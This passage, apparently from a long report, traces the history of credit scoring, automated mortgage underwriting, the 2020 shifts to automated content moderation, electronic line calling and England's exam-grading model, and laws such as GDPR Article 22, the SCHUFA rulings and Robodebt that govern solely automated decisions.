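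Fair Isaac wrote to fifty of the country's leading lenders proposing credit scoring, and one replied, a Missouri subsidiary of the fourth-largest finance company. The subsidiary was using the first scorecards by 1958. Clerks added up the points by hand, so the designers preferred to ask at most ten or twelve questions. By 1969, seven scorecards covered the parent company's 800 offices, but according to a company history, lenders did not noticeably warm to scoring until about 1972. Cost was one obstacle, because Fair Isaac built each scorecard from a single lender's records. In 1978, Fair told a Senate hearing that lenders still used scoring in only 20–30% of decisions on credit applications.

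### A law against judging people by their group

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from considering sex or marital status. Congress extended it in 1976 to race, religion, national origin and age, among other things. A federal commission had recommended scoring in 1972 as a way to make lenders more accurate and therefore fairer. But Leonor Sullivan, who led the House subcommittee responsible for the bill, wanted lenders to consider the individual, not "statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors." The US Commission on Civil Rights told Congress that lenders should not use statistical findings to assess applicants.

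Fair Isaac and its customers fought the bans. At the 1978 hearing, a senator asked Fair whether the law should let him consider race, and he answered that it should if race helped predict repayment. He argued that if Congress wanted lenders to accept more women or more black applicants, it should set a figure that everyone could see and measure. Congress kept the bans, which applied to both scorecards and loan officers.

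Fair Isaac then gained customers from the law it had opposed. The law favoured scorecards mainly as a side effect of making lenders prove that they were consistent. A lender with a scorecard could show a court that it had put every applicant through the same calculation, whereas a manager's impression was hard to defend. In 1976 the American Bankers Association's magazine told banks without point-scoring to start using it "fast, and well." Robert Sanderson, a Fair Isaac veteran, told Poon that the Act had been a real benefit to the company.

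Regulation B, the Federal Reserve's rules for applying the Act, defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that this definition serves only to determine whether a system may take age into account. A lender may also use a system that does not meet the definition, which the regulation then classifies as judgmental. The Federal Reserve (2010) told Congress that no system may use race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The regulator of national banks endorsed scoring more clearly in 1997, when it stated that if a lender relies on scores alone, two applicants with different scores are not "similarly situated," so treating them differently is not discrimination between similar applicants.

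One critic, the marketing scholar Noel Capon, argued in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978) that a point system can be objective and still let lenders discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. He returned to the subject in *Credit Scoring Systems* (1982). The sample scorecard shows how such discrimination can happen. The invented applicant would have scored 189 and got the loan if she had left her income blank.

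### Did the scores remove prejudice?

Household Finance, a large lender, used to have its staff mark applicants' race on a form. When one of its executives told Fair Isaac he felt that black customers repaid less reliably than comparable white ones, Isaac had his team build two scorecards from Household's data, one with race and one without. They performed equally well, and Household got scorecards without race. But Household had also tried a scoring guide that gave applicants different points by race, which it abandoned in 1970. Whether a scorecard contained prejudice or exposed it therefore depended on what its makers put in.

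Poon points out that Isaac's test also had a gap. Its data came only from people Household had chosen to lend to, so nobody knew how rejected applicants would have repaid.

Mortgages provide better evidence. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, both introduced automated underwriting in the mid-1990s. Their programs take in the whole application, including a credit score, and recommend whether to lend. Mortgage lenders wanted to process applications faster, and a study by the Boston Federal Reserve had raised concern about racial discrimination. Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked both companies to assure her in writing that automated underwriting would be good for borrowers.

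*Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reprints the results of an earlier study by Gates, Perry and Zorn, which ran about 1,000 existing loans through Freddie Mac's program, Loan Prospector. Human underwriters had already rated each loan "accept" or "caution." The table combines the published figures. A delinquency rate of 1 is the sample average, and delinquent means at least 90 days overdue.

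| Who rated the loans | Rated "accept" | Delinquency among "accept" loans | Delinquency among "caution" loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 52% | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 45% | 0.21 | 1.63 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87% | 0.70 | 3.08 |

The loans the underwriters accepted went bad about as often as those they had doubts about, so their ratings were almost no use here. The 2000 version of the program accepted far more loans than the underwriters did, and a smaller share of the loans it accepted became delinquent.

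However, all three researchers worked for Freddie Mac, which had an interest in defending its product. The test covered only loans that had been made, all from one lender's affordable-housing programme. It left out any applicants the underwriters had turned away, perhaps rightly, so it may understate human skill. I still doubt that these flaws alone explain so large a gap.

Collins, Harvey and Nigro (2002), in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review*, found that one bank would have refused more low- and moderate-income applicants by strictly applying its own scoring model than by using a simple judgmental system.

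*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett et al., 2022) found that black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers who posed the same risk. The gap persisted at online lenders, where no loan officer was involved. It was about as large there as elsewhere for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though smaller for some government-insured loans. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) estimated that black and Hispanic borrowers would be less likely than others to gain if lenders replaced older statistical models of default with machine learning, in which a program finds complex patterns in data on its own. Scores can be more accurate than people and still leave groups unequal, because income and credit history are already unequal.

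### The program changed the standard too

Early versions of Fannie Mae's program mostly applied its existing manual rules, while Freddie Mac's used new ones based on statistics. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) used this difference to separate the effect of the new rules from that of automation itself. Lenders who adopted Freddie Mac's program made about 10% more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income. House prices rose faster where these lenders had a larger share of the market. Automation itself saved only about four days per application.

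A bank that bought the program to save time also adopted a different standard for how much debt a family could carry. Freddie Mac had chosen the new rules deliberately but kept their details secret, so neither the bank nor its customers could examine them.

### What was left for the loan officer

Loan Prospector rated most loans "accept" or "caution," and a human underwriter could still approve a "caution" loan. Some lenders ran every application through a program and had people read only those it did not accept, so people seldom had a chance to overturn an acceptance. By 2023 lenders used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's program for about two-thirds of new US mortgages.

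Cost and law both discouraged overrides. Manual work reduced the profit on a loan, and an officer who made an exception for one applicant might have to explain why he had refused another with the same score. Poon notes that some lending software shows branch staff only the final decision, so they have no review to perform, not even a nominal one. In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

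Loan officers still judge some applications. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) reports that the use of automated underwriting for car loans varies widely, even within the same lender. But a 2007 Federal Reserve report to Congress pointed out that officers who still use their judgment often see a credit score as well.

### From one lender's customers to everyone

Each early scorecard predicted how people would repay one lender on one kind of loan. A Dallas bank was amazed to find that its credit card scorecard did not separate good customers from bad ones on another of its credit products. In 1989, Fair Isaac released a universal score that any lender could buy, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*. People came to think of the score as a fact about the borrower, and it became easy to use for other purposes.

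Many US landlords now check the scores of prospective tenants, and in most states insurers use credit histories to help set car and home premiums. Employers who check applicants' credit generally see a report without a score. Each of these uses needs its own evidence, because someone who pays a credit card late may still drive carefully or be good at her job. Insurers can test their scores against claims, but employers seldom have comparable data on the people they didn't hire. Congress debated at length which questions a lender could ask, but these other uses mostly spread one industry at a time.

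### The rules in 2026

For decades Regulation B recognised the "effects test," under which a neutral-looking lending rule could be illegal if it hurt a protected group disproportionately and the lender could not justify it. The test mattered for credit scores because they consist of such rules. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which had taken over the regulation from the Federal Reserve in 2011, removed the test. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if lenders deliberately use them as stand-ins for characteristics such as race. To challenge a score, a regulator would therefore have to prove what the people who designed or used it intended.

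The rule took effect on 21 July. It leaves state laws and the Fair Housing Act unchanged, so it matters more for credit cards and car loans than for mortgages (Mondaq, 2026, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*). The Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing disparate impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Two civil rights and community organisations sued over the CFPB's rule in October, their lawyers announced (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

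The rule's core changes don't affect the duty to give refused applicants reasons, which also dates from the 1970s. Reasons are easy to find with a scorecard. The invented applicant lost 29 points for her credit record and 14 for her time in her job, compared with the highest possible score, so the lender could give her those two reasons. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one answer can depend on hundreds of others, and the lender may struggle to say which of them led to the refusal. The CFPB said in 2022 that complexity is no excuse for failing to give specific reasons. An agency can withdraw guidance like this, but the duty is in the Act, so only Congress can repeal it.

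## Do emergency shifts to automated decisions get reversed afterwards?

In 2020, software took over three kinds of decisions from people because of Covid-19. Social media companies sent home the staff who judged posts and videos, tennis tournaments cut the number of officials on court, and England cancelled its school exams. Today people mark England's exams again, social media companies have brought back only some human review, and most big tennis tournaments have no line judges.

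In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government took on new powers in each great crisis of the twentieth century and gave up only some of them afterwards. He compared this to a ratchet. People whose jobs or incomes depend on a new power defend it, and the public gets used to it. For example, employers still withhold income tax from Americans' pay under a system that Congress adopted in 1943, during the Second World War.

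When automation stays above its pre-emergency level, some of the increase may have happened without the emergency. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software makes 40% of a company's decisions in 2019 and that this share is growing by five percentage points a year. An emergency pushes it to 80% in 2020, and by 2022 it has settled at 60%. That is 20 points higher than in 2019, but the share would have reached 55% without the emergency, so the emergency accounts for only five of those points.

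### The reviewers go home

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software typically flagged a video and a person then judged it. People cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Facebook also relied on people for difficult cases, but its software already removed posts that it rated as near-certain violations. King and Gotimer (2020) acknowledge in *How We Review Content* that Facebook had let automated systems act first on spam for years.

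In March 2020, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter announced that software would do more of their content moderation. Human reviewers couldn't simply do the work from home, partly because it involved private data and disturbing images. YouTube said it would "temporarily" rely more on technology and that automated systems would remove some content without human review. Facebook warned that it expected "to make more mistakes," in a statement quoted in Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation*. Twitter promised not to ban anyone permanently without human review, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*. In *As content moderators go home content could go down* (2020), the human rights group WITNESS criticised Facebook for being less forthcoming.

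YouTube then chose to let its software remove more videos, accepting that some innocent ones would be lost, rather than limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check and leave up some harmful ones. Removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter (2020). Removals for suspected violent extremism or danger to children more than tripled. To limit the damage from mistaken removals, YouTube mostly did not issue strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed.

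Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and that videos restored after an appeal rose from 41,000 to 161,000. The success rate of appeals therefore rose from about a quarter to about half. People are more likely to appeal if they think they will win, so this rate can't be applied to all removals. Restored videos rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of removals, but the true error rate could be much higher because over 97% of removals were never appealed.

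At Facebook and Instagram, the effect depended on the type of content. The table combines figures from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020), and Gizmodo (2020).

| Posts acted on in 2020, in millions | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
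| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | About 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Facebook attributed the rise in hate speech removals mainly to better detection software. Removals of child sexual content on Instagram halved and then recovered. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, explained on a press call in August that people make some of the finer judgments about such images and that reviewers could not look at them at home with their families around (Facebook, *Press Call Transcript*, 2020).

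The number of suicide and self-injury posts that Facebook acted on also fell, from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 911,000 in the second. Facebook blamed the shortage of reviewers, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the number had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 and the reviewers only went home in March.

### Reviewers came back to a different job

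In September 2020 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. He conceded that machines could not be as precise as people and said nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment or medical misinformation required human judgment. By August, Facebook had also brought many reviewers back online and returned a small number to its offices to handle the most graphic material.

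But Facebook did not return to its earlier way of reviewing content. King and Gotimer announced that "moving forward" its automated systems would be the first to review more content across all types of violations. Human reviewers would be less likely to see reports of minor violations that few people were viewing, and would spend more time on appeals and training the software. That November, Facebook (2020) described the change as already in place. On a page still online in May 2026, Meta, as the company is now called, explains that technology ranks posts for human review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules.

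The shift had begun before the pandemic. Rosen told reporters that Facebook had "expedited some work which was already underway," and a radio report carried by Michigan Public (2020) described the outbreak as accelerating a move to algorithms. A manager may welcome an emergency that lets her quickly introduce a reform she has wanted for years. Facebook announced the change publicly, so this was not pure erosion, but users had no say in it, and in the second quarter many of them could not appeal against a removal.

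### What Europe's database can and cannot measure

Since September 2023, the Digital Services Act, an EU law, has required platforms to file their moderation decisions in a public database. Each entry, called a statement of reasons, records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated, according to the European Commission's *API and Schema*.

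By early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions in those statements as fully automated. Most of the statements come from Google Shopping and concern product listings, according to Maynard, in *DSA statements of reasons*, so we can infer little about social media from that percentage.

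In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025 with the summary reports that the same companies have to publish.

| Platform | What its statements record | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | Its summary report lists 259 million removals and other restrictions on its own initiative, the database 169 million |
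| Pinterest | 99% detected by people, then decided with partial automation | Its summary report gives very high levels of full automation |
| Facebook and Instagram | No fully automated decisions | Their summary reports describe extensive automated moderation |
| X (formerly Twitter) | Almost no automation | It supposedly handled nearly all these posts by hand on the day they appeared |

X also reported 21 million restrictions it had imposed on its own initiative, none of which appear in the database. These contradictions are not new. An audit of the database's first 100 days, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), found that platforms only partly followed its structure. *Automated Transparency* (2024) criticised that structure for leaving platforms too much discretion.

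Some of the confusion may be about what counts as a decision. On the 2020 press call, Rosen described automation as a way to extend one reviewer's decision to many more posts. Suppose a reviewer removes a photograph and software then removes 10,000 copies of it. One company might call the removal of the copies fully automated, while another might call it partially automated because a person judged the original. Trujillo and his colleagues want the Commission to define these terms more precisely.

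Moderation software can have an accuracy near 100% and still miss many violations. Facebook reports an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. If 100 out of 100,000 posts broke the rules, software with these figures might remove 52 of them, along with two posts that didn't. Its precision, the share of removals that were right, would be 52 out of 54, or 96%. Its recall, the share of violations it caught, would be 52%. It would classify 99,950 posts correctly, so its accuracy would round to 100% even though it missed 48 violations. YouTube reports a recall of 0.15% for users' videos and 99.96% for advertisements. Such a large gap suggests that YouTube calculated the two figures in different ways.

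Even with perfect data, the database could not show how much of the emergency shift survived, because it has no entries from 2019.

Users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). But in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let users challenge its decisions effectively (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

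### Three companies after 2024

In January 2025 Meta cut back its automated enforcement. Its software kept searching for serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but for lesser ones Meta would wait until someone reported a post. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Meta also promised more staff for appeals. The decisions taken away from software mostly did not go back to people, because nobody decides whether an insulting post should stay up unless someone reports it.

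TikTok continued to replace reviewers. In 2025 it moved to close its Berlin moderation team of about 150 people, who went on strike. It also put several hundred British jobs at risk, though some of that work was to go to other offices and outside contractors rather than to software. TikTok defended the plan by noting that automation already made more than 85% of its removals.

YouTube's staffing is less clear. The company had roughly 10,000 reviewers in 2020. For the second half of 2025, it reported 6,024 moderators who were not assigned to a particular language, but it did not explain the figure, which may exclude other moderators. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't establish that YouTube cut 40% of its reviewers.

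### Tennis loses its line judges

In professional tennis, line judges used to call whether a ball was in or out, and the umpire could overrule them. From 2006, players at some big tournaments could challenge a limited number of calls. Hawk-Eye, a system that uses several cameras to reconstruct the ball's path, then decided whether the ball was in. So a machine was deciding disputed calls long before the pandemic, although people still made the first call. In 2017 the men's tour tried a tournament in Milan with no line judges.

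In 2020 the US Open tennis tournament used fully electronic line calling on every court except its two largest, to reduce the number of people on site. The Australian Open used it on all courts in 2021, and so did the US Open later that year. In 2023 the men's tour announced that all its events would switch in 2025. Wimbledon also switched in 2025, replacing about 300 line judges. By then the organisers had years of experience with the system and no longer had to keep people apart, so the emergency alone cannot explain these later decisions.

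At Wimbledon in July 2025, an operator accidentally turned off part of the line-calling system on Centre Court, so it failed to call a ball that had landed out. The umpire had the point replayed. In response, the club removed the operators' ability to turn the system off during a match, but it did not bring back the line judges.

The French Open kept its line judges in 2025, and its organisers decided to keep them for 2026. The tournament is played on clay, where the ball leaves a mark that the umpire can inspect. Other clay tournaments have switched to electronic calls. In Madrid in 2025, Alexander Zverev disagreed with an electronic call, photographed the mark with his phone and received a warning for it. The camera system estimates where the ball landed, but a mark can be misleading too, so his photograph did not prove the call wrong. On clay, though, players can at least compare the call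 with a visible mark.

### A grade for an exam nobody sat

In March 2020, England's government cancelled that summer's exams. Teachers instead submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected teachers to be generous, so it used a statistical model to keep results in line with earlier years.

Suppose 30 pupils at a school took chemistry, and in recent years 10% of its chemistry pupils had got an A or better. Before adjusting for this year's pupils' earlier exam results, the model would give an A or better to about three of them, starting with those their teachers had ranked highest. A pupil ranked fourth would miss out even if her teachers were sure she deserved an A. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because there was too little data for the model, and this exemption tended to help private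 schools.

On 13 August pupils received their A-level results, which universities use to select students. About 39% of the grades were lower than teachers had proposed, and pupils who had lost university places protested. The model's critics were right that it treated individuals unfairly. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system on 11 August, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way and let pupils have their teachers' grades unless the calculated ones were higher. The share of A-level grades at A or better then rose to over 38%, compared with about a quarter in 2019, so Ofqual had been right to expect generous grades from teachers.

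### Why only the exam model was withdrawn

The pupils all learned on the same morning that a formula had harmed them, many could name the university place they had lost, and their parents could vote. The owner of a wrongly removed video usually finds out alone, and other users don't know the video is gone. Tennis errors are easy to see, but there are few of them, and the umpire can have a point replayed.

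The grades were also unusually easy to reverse. Teachers had already submitted theirs, so the government had a complete set of human decisions ready to use. YouTube had no such set for 11.4 million videos, and people would have had to watch them. Facebook kept paying the reviewers it sent home, which made it easier to resume human review. A tournament that stops hiring line judges for several years would have to find and train new ones. It would also have to give up a system it had paid for, though money already spent is not by itself a good reason to keep it.

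A fixed end date doesn't seem to explain the remaining differences between these cases. Some emergency laws have one in the form of a sunset clause, which makes them expire unless legislators renew them. Ofqual built its exam model for a single summer, whereas YouTube promised a "temporary" change without naming a date. But the exam model failed within days, before it was due to end, and an expiry date would not have persuaded tennis organisers to drop a system they preferred.

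Higgs's ratchet fits Facebook best, because an emergency measure became normal practice and the company had already wanted to move in that direction. It fits tennis less well, because organisers could reasonably conclude that cameras judge where a ball lands better than people do. Where a ball landed is a narrow factual question, unlike what grade a pupil would have earned in an exam she never took.

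When the pandemic forced England to cancel exams again in 2021, the government let teachers decide the grades rather than repair the 2020 grading formula. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised to trust teachers over algorithms. Exams returned in 2022.

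## How have laws that require a human decision been loosened or tightened?

Some countries have written a human-authority norm into law, so readers can trace its history by comparing the old wording with the new. The longest line of such laws began in France in 1978 and now covers decisions about loans, jobs and benefits across the EU. These laws limit solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement. Lawmakers have since widened what a machine may decide alone, while some courts and American states have narrowed it.

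### One loan refusal under five laws

Suppose Anna applies online for a €5,000 loan. The bank's program predicts from her payment history that she may not repay, and it refuses her within seconds, without any employee seeing the application.

In 1974, Le Monde revealed a French government plan to link its files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to a data protection law in 1978, and the French Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) gives its final text. A company or public authority that assessed someone's behaviour could not use an automated profile as the "seul fondement", or sole basis, of its decision. If Anna's score counted as a profile, the bank would have broken the law by refusing her on the score alone, since the article made no exception for contracts. It could have complied by having an employee look at her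 payslips as well. Judges could not base such a decision on an automated profile even if they had other evidence too.

France largely inspired the EU's 1995 directive, according to a later government bill published by the Assemblée nationale. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing of data" that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness. But it allowed such decisions when a company was making a contract with a customer. If the customer didn't get what she had asked for, the company had to protect her interests, for instance by letting her give her point of view. Anna's bank could therefore refuse her automatically as long as she could then explain that the missed payments were her former husband's. Member states wrote the directive into national law in different ways. Britain, for example, let people demand in writing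 that an organisation not decide about them by computer alone.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, still covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it narrowed the contract exception to automated decisions that were "necessary" for the contract. European regulators advised that an automated decision is not necessary if a less intrusive method would also work, and review by a loan officer might be such a method. The bank could avoid that argument by getting Anna's explicit consent or by relying on a national law that permitted automated refusals. If it relied on consent or the contract, she could insist on human intervention, put her case and contest the refusal.

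**The UK, 2025.** Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce recommended deleting Article 22, but most people who answered that consultation question opposed this. Ministers then proposed a milder change, but their bill lapsed when they called the 2024 election. The next government put nearly the same text into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the change has applied since February 2026. Anna's bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions unless its decision uses especially sensitive data such as her health records. It must tell her about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement," so a clerk signing every refusal unread should not count as human involvement.

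On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its digital omnibus, a package to simplify EU data rules (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the explanation that solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met." Under the proposal, a bank could treat an automated loan refusal as necessary for the contract even if a loan officer could have made the decision. The applicant would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

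| Law | Can the bank refuse Anna without a person? | What she can demand |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 | No, if the score is a profile | To know and contest the reasoning |
| EU directive, 1995 | Yes, with safeguards | A chance to put her view, or a similar safeguard |
| GDPR, 2018 | Only if necessary for the contract, with her explicit consent, or if a law permits it | A human, a hearing and a way to contest the refusal |
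| UK, 2025 | Yes, unless it uses especially sensitive data | The same, plus information about the decision |
| Commission proposal, 2025 | Yes, if the decision is necessary for the contract, even if a person could make it | The same as under the GDPR |

The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi policy officer Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warns in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful "simply because the business model depends on it." A bank that lends only through an app and promises an answer within 60 seconds could argue that it cannot use a loan officer. But the Commission can reasonably reply that a bank could nearly always hire more people to read applications, so a strict reading of "necessary" would leave the contract exception covering almost nothing.

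National governments have partly backed away from the proposal. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by March 2026 a draft from the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. A May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) again described a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, but it apparently kept the sentence stating that a bank may automate a decision even if a human could make it. That sentence could matter more to Anna than the wording of the right, because it determines what counts as "necessary."

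The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the Council's agreed position on 21 October. The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several changes to the GDPR but none to its rules on automated decisions. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the Parliament is expected to agree its own in February. The two will then negotiate, and until they finish, Article 22 remains as it was in 2018.

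### Loosening a rule without repealing it

Britain replaced most of its ban on fully automated decisions with safeguards. Lawmakers and courts have also loosened requirements for a human decision by interpreting bans narrowly, adding exceptions, or treating a computer's output as an official's decision.

A narrow reading of "solely" can put a decision outside the law without any change to the statute. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the scores of SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, as preparation for a decision that the lender would make. If an employee of the lender then made the final decision, it was not solely automated and the law did not restrict it, however much the employee relied on the score.

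France widened the exceptions when it adapted its law to the GDPR in 2018. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale restated the ban on solely automated decisions and listed exceptions, including individual decisions by public authorities. The final law contains this exception but bars authorities from using especially sensitive data and requires them to be able to explain in detail how the program reached its result. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, added that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

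The stricter rule for judges remained after these changes. *Amendement N° COM-60* (Joissains, 2018), submitted on behalf of the Senate's law committee, proposed that no court decision be based on profiling. The final law was worded differently but kept a separate ban for the courts that does not include the word "sole."

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, the official in charge of the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions. A decision by such a program "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary." If a program cancels a man's unemployment payment, the law treats the Secretary as having cancelled it, even if she was unaware of it. This legal fiction makes someone responsible and gives the man a decision to appeal against, but it also lets the department comply with a law that names a human decision-maker without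 any human deciding his case.

German law is more restrictive. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue an administrative act entirely by machine if another legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgment. For example, a tax office can automatically assess a straightforward income tax return because tax law provides for this. If the law requires the office to weigh what would be fair, an official still has to make the decision. But parliament can remove this obstacle to automation by replacing the official's discretion with a fixed rule.

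### Does a decision need a mind?

Without a deeming law, a court may have to determine whether a computer's output is a decision. This question arose in Australia after the tax office wrote to a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, in December 2014. The office offered to accept about A$839,000 by the end of January, in a letter that said this figure included interest. He paid on time, but the office later demanded more interest. It explained that an official had entered some details into a program, which had produced the letter from a template. The official had not meant to cancel any interest.

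In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The tax office's letter was an outward expression, but the official had not reached a conclusion about cancelling the interest, so there was no decision to bind the tax office. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when machines increasingly do some or all of the deciding, and that people should be able to rely on what looks like an official decision.

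The majority's rule protected the agency in this case, though it appears to protect human authority. Pintarich could not have known what the official was thinking. If courts applied the same rule to a fully automated refusal, the applicant might have no decision to challenge, because nobody had thought about her case. Kerr's approach would give her one, but it would also accept that a machine can make decisions. The High Court declined to hear an appeal, so the majority's view stands for laws without a deeming clause.

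### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that the authority to automate a decision does not make the decision lawful. From 2015 the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported to it with the income employers had reported to the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the system spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculated how much the government had overpaid them. Officials had previously treated such differences mainly as a reason to investigate.

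Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she correctly claims unemployment benefit. The system averages her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 a fortnight. Suppose also, for illustration, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The system then calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, and it bills her for A$2,600 that she does not owe.

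In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that an averaged income alone could not prove a debt. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Section 6A allowed a computer program's decision to count as the Secretary's, but the Secretary had no power to demand money that people did not owe.

The government announced Robodebt as a way to save money, so the change was not gradual erosion. But the automation depended on lowering the standard of proof for debts, and that decision was hidden. The royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 found that the social services department's lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the law. Ministers took the proposal to cabinet without that advice. Requiring officials to ask for payslips in each case would probably have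 prevented most of the false debts, but so would a program that could not raise a debt without payslips.

### The score becomes the decision

In December 2023 the EU's highest court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about SCHUFA from the one the German court had reached in 2014. A lender had turned down a woman after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it answered only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

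The court held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges saw that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in the law. The agency could tell applicants who asked for an explanation that it had decided nothing, while the bank that had formally decided might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

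The ruling also settled an old dispute over whether Article 22 is a right that people must invoke or a ban that applies automatically. The court treated it as a prohibition in principle, so Article 22 binds the bank even if Anna doesn't object. This matters because many applicants have never heard of Article 22. De Cooman examines this dispute in light of the case, along with three others, including what counts as a decision when profiling has several stages and what "solely" means when a person is involved.

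Under the ruling, a credit agency can still rely on an exception in Article 22. The court also did not say how closely a bank must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly." A bank that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 seems to qualify, but one that follows it in 80 might argue that it does not. The case concerned a score from another company, so the judges did not decide what happens if a bank calculates its own score and an employee approves each refusal.

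Dutch judges have examined how much people contributed to a decision. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted that Uber's employees had been sufficiently involved in removing drivers accused of fraud from its app. The appeal court disagreed in 2023 because Uber had not shown that the employees' role was more than symbolic. For example, it had not shown what qualifications they had or that they had spoken to the drivers. Better records of what the employees had considered would have strengthened Uber's case, even if fewer of them had signed off on each decision.

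In February 2025 the EU's highest court strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian woman had been denied a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of which data the check had used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The right makes an automated decision easier to contest, though it does not require a person to make the decision.

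### A duty to oversee, sixteen months late

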